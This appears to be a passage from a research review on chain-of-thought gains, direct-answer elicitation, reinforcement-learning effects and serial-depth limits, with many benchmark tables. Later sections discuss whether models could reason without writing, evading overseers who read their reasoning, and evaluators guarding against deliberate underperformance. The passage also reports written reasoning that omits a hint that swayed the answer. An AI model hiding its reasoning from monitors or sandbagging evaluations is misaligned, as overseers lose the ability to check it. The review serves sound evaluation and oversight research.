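| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 32.8 | −2.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 18.3 | −1.3 |
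| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 16.9 | 5.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 35.3 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 23.2 | 11.9 |

After the better elicitation, the trained model was still 5 to 12 points ahead on the four sets of harder competition problems, and about half of the apparent benefit of training remained on AIME 2024. Training may have taught the model something it needed for those problems, or made it more reliable over long solutions. But a better prompt might close the rest of the gap.

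Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B themselves for 300 steps, and the trained model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024. The base model scored 30.0% with the opening "Alright," so the opening alone could account for the whole gain from training. The contrast with Olmo might mean that a short training run mostly makes good openings more likely and a longer one does more, but the models also differ in other ways.

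### The case that the ability was already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that reasoning training adds little ability. They compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

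Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct responses to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. Programming results showed the same pattern, and luck plays little part there. But the programming and image experiments started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so only the mathematics results compare base models with trained ones.

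Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model. These responses were about as probable as the base model's own more likely responses, which suggests that training favoured solutions the base model could already write. They checked this on only two problems.

Two other lines of work support the view that reasoning training brings out abilities the base model already has. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes when a model uses reasoning computations already present in its base model. Karan and Du used a sampling method that favours responses with high probability under the base model. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) counts this among several methods that reproduce much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

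Yang separated the gain from training into three parts for 20 released models. "Finishing" is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems where the reverse happened. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

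*Finishing* shows how a token limit can create a shortfall in chain-of-thought scores. On problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%. When the starting models could use about 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%. These starting models had already learned to reason at length from other models' examples, so the results show what further reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model rather than to a base model.

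### The case that training adds ability

Pass@k can fall even when a model has gained new abilities, because it combines results from many problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one in eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model writes, making it fail problems it could solve before. In one run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

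During the same kind of training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Training only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that training can extend what a model can do within 256 attempts. But a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, though very rarely.

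Pass@k doesn't always fall with training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% as a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K. They still concluded that the model mostly became better at choosing among solutions it already had. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, a 2025 study of several domains, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on competition problems, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did.

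Reasoning training most clearly adds ability on tasks that the starting model could not do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the model never solved, so rewarding only complete solutions gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, but for about 450 steps the model still completely solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. They then rewarded only complete solutions, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the tasks. This ability can hardly have been latent in the starting model, since it took hundreds of steps of specially designed rewards to appear.

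Partial credit can also make a rare behaviour much more common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that partial credit raised a small model's success at producing a target film quotation from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, where ordinary rewards had failed. This is weaker evidence of a new ability, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

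*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming well, so reinforcement learning has less to add there. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on models taken from early in pretraining raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 on GSM8K. This fits the same explanation, because those models had seen less text and had more left to learn.

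Evidence from inside the network is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. It also describes other reasoning features that the base model already had and that training only strengthened.

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reasoning training can add abilities, but on familiar mathematics benchmarks, much of the measured gain comes from abilities that better elicitation can also bring out. These experiments used fairly small models, so they can't establish an upper limit on how much ability the strongest current models gain from their much heavier training.

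### Addition at three stages of training

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, followed one assistant, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through three stages of training: example answers, preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model added numbers of two, four or six digits. In 47 + 38, for example, 7 + 8 makes 15, so the model must carry a 1 into the tens column. Because the correct carries are known, Dalton could look for them inside the network as well as in the written steps.

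Linear classifiers could predict the carries from the network's internal states about equally well after the first and last stages. At the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, they identified the carry into a column 71% of the time after the first stage and 74% after the last, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. But changing the internal states to reverse a carry didn't reliably change the answer in the expected way, so the model may not use the information in the form the classifiers detect.

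The written steps helped by different amounts at each stage. The table covers problems for which the model finished its response both with and without the steps.

| After training on | Problems | Answer only | With written steps | Gain in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 5.0 | 0.134 |
| Preference pairs | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 | 0.410 |
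| Checkable rewards | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | 6.2 | 0.034 |

Only the final model gained significantly from written steps. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to benefit from them, because a significant gain at one stage and a non-significant gain at another may not differ significantly from each other. Dalton tested the difference directly on 290 problems that both models had finished. The gain was 2.4 points after the first stage and 6.2 after the last, a difference of 3.8 points that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 9.7).

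On those 290 problems, the direct scores were almost identical, at 86.6% and 86.9%. The apparent rise from 79.1% to 86.9% in the table therefore comes from a difference in which problems were scored. The final model often failed to finish its reasoning on six-digit problems, which removed many of the hardest ones from its score.

There is some evidence that the final model writes better reasoning steps. In a separate test on 100 problems, Dalton gave each model the other's completed reasoning. The first-stage model answered 89% correctly after its own steps and 96% after the final model's. The final model answered 91% correctly after the first-stage model's steps and 95% after its own. Accuracy therefore depended more on which model wrote the steps than on which model read them. But without any steps, the first-stage model scored 99% and the final model 98% on the same problems, so the advantage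 of the final model's steps was mainly that they lowered accuracy less.

### Recalling facts step by step

Reasoning models also do better on tests of factual recall, which is surprising if they learned the facts in pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of ordinary assistants and reasoning models. One benchmark, MedConceptsQA, tests whether models know what medical codes mean. Code 57.95, for example, stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model can try to recall this directly, or first recall the chapter and group the code belongs to.

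The researchers used a direct prompt, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and a structured prompt that told the model to work down the hierarchy. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Assistant | Direct | Chain of thought | Structured | Reasoning model's lead, direct | Reasoning model's lead, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.1% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 78.5% | 26.8 | −1.1 |
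| Kimi-K2 | 59.5% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 23.9 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9% | 73.4% | 87.5% | 20.6 | 3.6 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the structured prompt closed about two thirds of the gap to its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Across all eight pairs, the reasoning models' average lead on this benchmark fell from 16.4 points to 2.1. The prompt gave the assistants a method but no facts, so they must already have known many of the answers they had failed to give. The results were less uniform on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, where Kimi-K2's gap grew slightly.

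An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt can understate how much written steps help. On MedConceptsQA, the eight assistants gained an average of 4.3 points over direct answers with the ordinary prompt and 13.8 with the structured one, a chain-of-thought shortfall of about 10 points. For Kimi-K2.5, the gain rose from 3.5 points to 17.6.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning itself helps a model recall facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on rare facts it didn't know and tested it on common facts of other kinds it had failed to recall in three attempts. It recalled 10.1% of them after reinforcement learning and 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The test facts weren't in the training data, so the model must already have known at least some of them. It still couldn't recall most of them, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had lost those or never learned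 them.

### What this says about helpfulness fine-tuning

Most of these studies can't show what helpfulness fine-tuning does, because they don't compare otherwise similar models with and without it. Wang and colleagues, in their Olmo and Qwen comparisons, and Yue and colleagues, in their mathematics experiments, apply reasoning training directly to a base model. Dalton starts with a model already trained on example answers. Zhang and colleagues compare released models and note that the differences between them may come from several stages of training.

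Olmo's base model had a chain-of-thought shortfall of at least 36 points without any helpfulness fine-tuning, because it had not learned to start its responses in a way that led to good reasoning. A large shortfall in an assistant therefore isn't evidence that helpfulness fine-tuning caused it.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that later training can remove much of this problem. Fixing the opening raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by only 1.6 points, from 92.1% to 93.7%, compared with 36 points for the base model. This fits the practitioners' view that turning a model into an assistant brings out its abilities. But the Instruct version also received reasoning training, so helpfulness fine-tuning may not be the cause.

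With thinking mode off, a fixed opening raised the scores of two other assistants, Qwen3-4B from 84.2% to 91.7% and Qwen3-14B from 87.3% to 93.5%, but it also roughly doubled the length of their responses. These gains and the medical-code results show that assistants can score well below their best even when they write out their reasoning.

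## What a chain-of-thought gain can show, and how to measure it

Suppose an assistant solves 20% of a set of problems directly and 80% with a chain of thought. People may conclude from this gain that the problems need several steps in sequence, that the assistant depends on what it writes, or that it reasons better than a model with a smaller gain. All three conclusions are weaker if the 20% understates how well the assistant can solve the problems directly, but the first has much more independent evidence than the other two.

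### The limit on steps in a single pass

Before producing its first output token, a transformer can pass a calculation through each layer only once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express this limit as a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, then find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a chain of only three, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that the chain has at most 11,662 operations.

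Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

longest chain ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each hidden state contains, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 1,024 tokens the longest chain is 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations, while writing 100 tokens of reasoning raises the total to roughly 240,000.

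Fine-tuning changes none of the quantities in the formula, so a base model and its assistant version have the same limit. If a problem needs a longer chain than the limit allows, neither prompting nor light training can get the model to work out the answer directly, so the gain from written steps is real.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks that seem to need long chains, such as squaring a number repeatedly or combining a series of rearrangements, like tracking cups as a magician swaps them. Without written steps, the networks needed very many layers or failed, but with them a few layers were enough. The proof that such tasks require written steps rests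 partly on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

The number of steps also affects how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), it adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if the number grows in proportion to that length.

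None of this shows that school mathematics needs written steps. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, which probably fit within a chain of 2,400 operations. GPT-2 Small, with far fewer parameters than Llama, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps. When an assistant fails to answer a GSM8K problem directly, the more likely reason is that it never learned to chain those steps internally, or that the test doesn't bring out the ability.

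### A test on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush tested whether a limit of this kind shows up on ordinary benchmarks. Three assistants answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, with at most 32 tokens for a direct answer (64 on MATH) and 2,048 for a chain of thought. Kurtulush predicted that written steps would help on GSM8K and MATH, where each step depends on the one before, and would leave scores unchanged or lower them on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where most questions ask for a fact. The table below shows the gains in percentage points.

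| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.0 | 67.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.9 | 55.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The gains on mathematics were large, and the predicted harm didn't appear. The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are weaker evidence, because the models already scored between 69% and 95% when answering directly and may have seen many of the questions in pretraining.

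Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by estimated number of steps, counting the calculations in the solution for GSM8K and the equations for MATH. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B.

| Benchmark and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
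| MATH, direct | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Direct accuracy fell steeply as the problems got longer, while accuracy with a chain of thought hardly changed. (The 7.1% is one correct answer out of 14.) An unfamiliar format alone should have lowered accuracy about as much on short problems as on long ones.

Still, the table also has a sign of a direct-answer shortfall. On single-step GSM8K problems, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 44 points, even though one step leaves nothing to chain. If a shortfall caused that whole gain and affected longer problems equally, chaining would account for only about 30 of the 74 points gained on problems with four to six steps. That figure is probably too low, because GSM8K problems are supposed to take at least two steps, so the step count must miss some of the work. The single-step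 group also has only 48 problems.

The steep fall also does not rule out suppression by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the model's chance of getting each unwritten step right from 90% to 80% (invented figures). Accuracy would drop by 10 points on a one-step problem and by 27 points, from 53% to 26%, on a six-step problem. Detecting such a change would require the base model's scores, but Kurtulush tested only assistants.

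The theorem that prompted the study can't settle this either. It guarantees that a transformer will fail to chain as many functions as it has layers, but only when the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculates that for Qwen 2.5 7B the prompt would need more than 10^(10^34) tokens, while the benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand. Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as motivation for the experiment, not as a prediction. The two conditions also differ in total computation, so the results are consistent with any explanation in which extra computation helps.

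One alternative explanation, that the models had memorised GSM8K answers, looks unlikely. If they had, changing the names and numbers in the problems should have altered the gains a great deal. The three gains were 65, 65 and 60 points on the changed problems, compared with 68, 60 and 54 on the originals.

### How much of the gain is computation

*To CoT or not to CoT?* extends the pattern well beyond three models. The researchers searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In the researchers' own tests, as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions that had an equals sign in them or in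 the response.

If models fell short of their ability whenever they answered directly, a chain of thought would raise scores in every subject. The lack of gains outside mathematics and logic is therefore evidence against a general shortfall. This evidence is limited because many of the other tests are multiple-choice, and models may be more used to answering with a single letter than with a bare number. MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, partly addresses this objection, since its answers are short phrases and a chain of thought still brought no overall improvement.

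The researchers then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. If a count of 48 people is 20% too high, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. Models first wrote a plan as a short program. Then either the model stated the result at once, the model worked through the program step by step, or a computer ran the program. For many models and datasets, writing the plan and stating the result at once produced only a small part of the gain. Working through the steps produced much more, and running the program usually did best.

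This is the best argument that much of the gain is real computation. A model that has just written a correct program has already produced many tokens and is clearly working on the problem, so if it then gets the result wrong, the missing piece is the calculation rather than a careful style or extra tokens. The experiments with trained models also support this, since a gap of about 27 points remained on GSM8K even after training on hundreds of thousands of bare answers. However, stating a program's result immediately is an unusual request, so some shortfall could remain here too.

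A small or negative gain doesn't show that a task needs no steps. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on tasks in which they had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. Direct answers beat chains of thought by 5.1 points on average, partly because the reasoning separated the examples from the answer. Replacing the reasoning with recited Shakespeare sonnets also generally lowered accuracy, and moving the reasoning before the examples recovered a good part of the loss. Written steps can therefore lower accuracy even as they add computation, and the measured gain is the net effect.

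### Whether the model depends on what it writes

People who oversee models by reading their reasoning want to know whether a model could do the same work without writing it down. A large chain-of-thought gain can wrongly suggest that it couldn't. If the assistant that scores 20% when answering directly could reach 60% with a better prompt, still answering directly, then it can solve many of the problems without written reasoning.

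The argument from chain length is safer for this purpose because it doesn't depend on how well anyone prompted the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reason that sufficiently long work must pass through the written text, which gives overseers something to read. But the argument covers only work too long for the model to do without writing, and it assumes a standard transformer. Sheffield and colleagues point out that some newer designs run the same layers repeatedly or feed hidden states back into the network. Such a model could reason at length before its first word, and its measured gain would then be the difference between written and unwritten reasoning.

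In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much models' answers depend on their reasoning. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about common sense, analysis and science before any reasoning and again after each step. The final answer differed from the first in 25% of cases for ordinary assistants, 24% for models with reasoning training, and 65% for models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning.

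The 65% could largely reflect poor first answers rather than better reasoning. These models started out much less certain than the ordinary assistants, which often matched their final accuracy. A model trained to answer only after long reasoning has had little practice at answering immediately, and weak direct answers would produce the same result even if its reasoning were no better.

A model can also depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out what decided the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a remark to some questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In some cases the reasoning never mentioned the professor, yet the model became more confident in the professor's option with each step. In others the reasoning credited the professor, but the model had been confident of the answer from the start.

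Correct answers don't always come from correct written steps. On one of the rule-finding tasks in *The Curse of CoT*, models worked out the right rule and applied it correctly in 5.3% of cases, but they gave the right answer in 16.7% of cases with a chain of thought. They must have reached many of those answers without using an explicit rule. Lanham and colleagues also found that a model can rely heavily on its steps and gain almost nothing from them. The size of a gain, whether large or small, is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on its written steps.

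### Whether one model reasons better than another

A larger chain-of-thought gain is weak evidence that one model reasons better than another. In Kurtulush's test on GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 32B scored higher than the 7B version both on direct answers (39.9% against 23.1%) and with a chain of thought (93.8% against 91.1%). The 7B model gained more, 68.0 points against 53.9, only because it started 16.8 points lower.

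The way to tell which of two models reasons better in writing is to compare their chain-of-thought scores, after equal effort to raise each model's score. Subtracting the direct scores instead measures how much each model improves when it is free to write.

### A comparison that would isolate helpfulness training

Studies so far that compare base models with assistants mostly measure either direct answers or chain-of-thought answers, not both. Studies that measure both mostly test only assistants. Filling this gap requires four scores, one for direct answers and one for chain-of-thought answers from each of two models, a base model and its tuned version. The figures below are invented.

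| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Tuned | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Tuned minus base | −10 | +5 | +15 |

The tuned model's gain is 15 points larger than the base model's. Of these, 5 come from its higher score with written reasoning and 10 from its lower direct score. Only the 10-point drop could reflect an ability that fine-tuning suppressed. A researcher who tested only the tuned model would see a gain of 55 points and could not tell that 10 of them came from the drop in the direct score.

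Even the 10 points might be an ability that fine-tuning destroyed. To find out, the researcher must try to recover it, for example with light training on easy problems and their answers, without reasoning. If the tuned model's direct score then rises to 30% and the base model's stays the same, fine-tuning had hidden the ability. If both rise by 10 points, the original test underestimated both models, and the gap between them is still unexplained. If neither rises, the ability may be gone, or the attempt may have been too weak to recover it.

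The four scores support these conclusions only if the tuned model has had no training after pretraining except helpfulness fine-tuning, which rules out most released assistants. The easiest place to start would be an open model family with a version released after each stage of training.

Equal effort means trying the same set of prompts, including solved examples, on both models and choosing the best prompt for each of the four scores on a separate set of problems. A single prompt for both would be unfair, because a base model does better with a document to continue and an assistant does better with an instruction. Sampling settings and the number of attempts should also match. *To CoT or not to CoT?* adds that a fully fair test would equalise computation too, for instance by combining the direct answers from several prompts.

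The researcher also has to count how many responses in the direct-answer condition contain any working, and report accuracy separately for those that contain none.

Using two graders would catch errors that otherwise look like findings, and someone should read every response on which the graders differ. An early draft of Kurtulush's study reported that chains of thought seriously lowered scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The grader took the first capital letter from A to D in each response, so when a model discussed the options in order, it recorded the answer as A. A second error left stray formatting markers in the code that models wrote for HumanEval, which made correct programs crash. Fixing it raised Qwen 2.5 32B's direct score from 15.9% to 62.2% and cut its chain-of-thought gain, which had seemed larger than its gain on GSM8K, to 23.2 points. Graders also disagreed widely on Math-500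 in the comparison of base and tuned models.

The test needs a fair number of problems. With 500 problems, and treating the scores as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points on the 10-point drop in direct answers and about 6 points on the 5-point improvement with a chain of thought. The drop would be clear, but the improvement might be chance. With 100 problems, neither would be clear.

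### How evaluators guard against scores that are too low

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities face the same problem with single scores. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits the developers who sign it to elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, such as better prompts, more computation at test time, access to tools, and fine-tuning. Developers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the malicious users they are worried about could. They must also guard against models that deliberately perform badly, and give their evaluators enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

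The Code also requires access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version. This deals with abilities that safety training hides, but not with any that helpfulness fine-tuning might hide, because a helpful-only model has had that training too. Fine-tuning the model further or testing the base model could reveal those abilities, but the Code doesn't specifically mention the base model.

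The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight AI companies report. The methods it lists include flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both raise the chance of seeing an ability that the model shows only rarely or only after long reasoning.

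Britain's AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Its protocol tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report the attempts that didn't work. With that record, readers of a study reporting a chain-of-thought gain could check whether the researchers had tried as hard to raise the direct-answer score as the chain-of-thought score.

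Evaluators want the highest score a model can reach, so they treat a chain of thought as one more way to raise it and have little reason to seek a good direct score. Using their methods unchanged to measure a chain-of-thought gain would shrink the chain-of-thought shortfall but not the direct-answer shortfall, and so would tend to overstate the gain. The safety margins that METR's example framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), calls for don't carry over either, because they suit a score that can only be too low, whereas a measured gain can be too high or too low.

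In 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed that developers also report the longest chain of operations their models can perform without writing. Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate an upper limit on that length before training, without elicitation. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 operations. The figure limits how much sequential work a direct answer can contain, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity the model has learned to use. Measuring that still requires a direct-answer test that brings out what the model can do.
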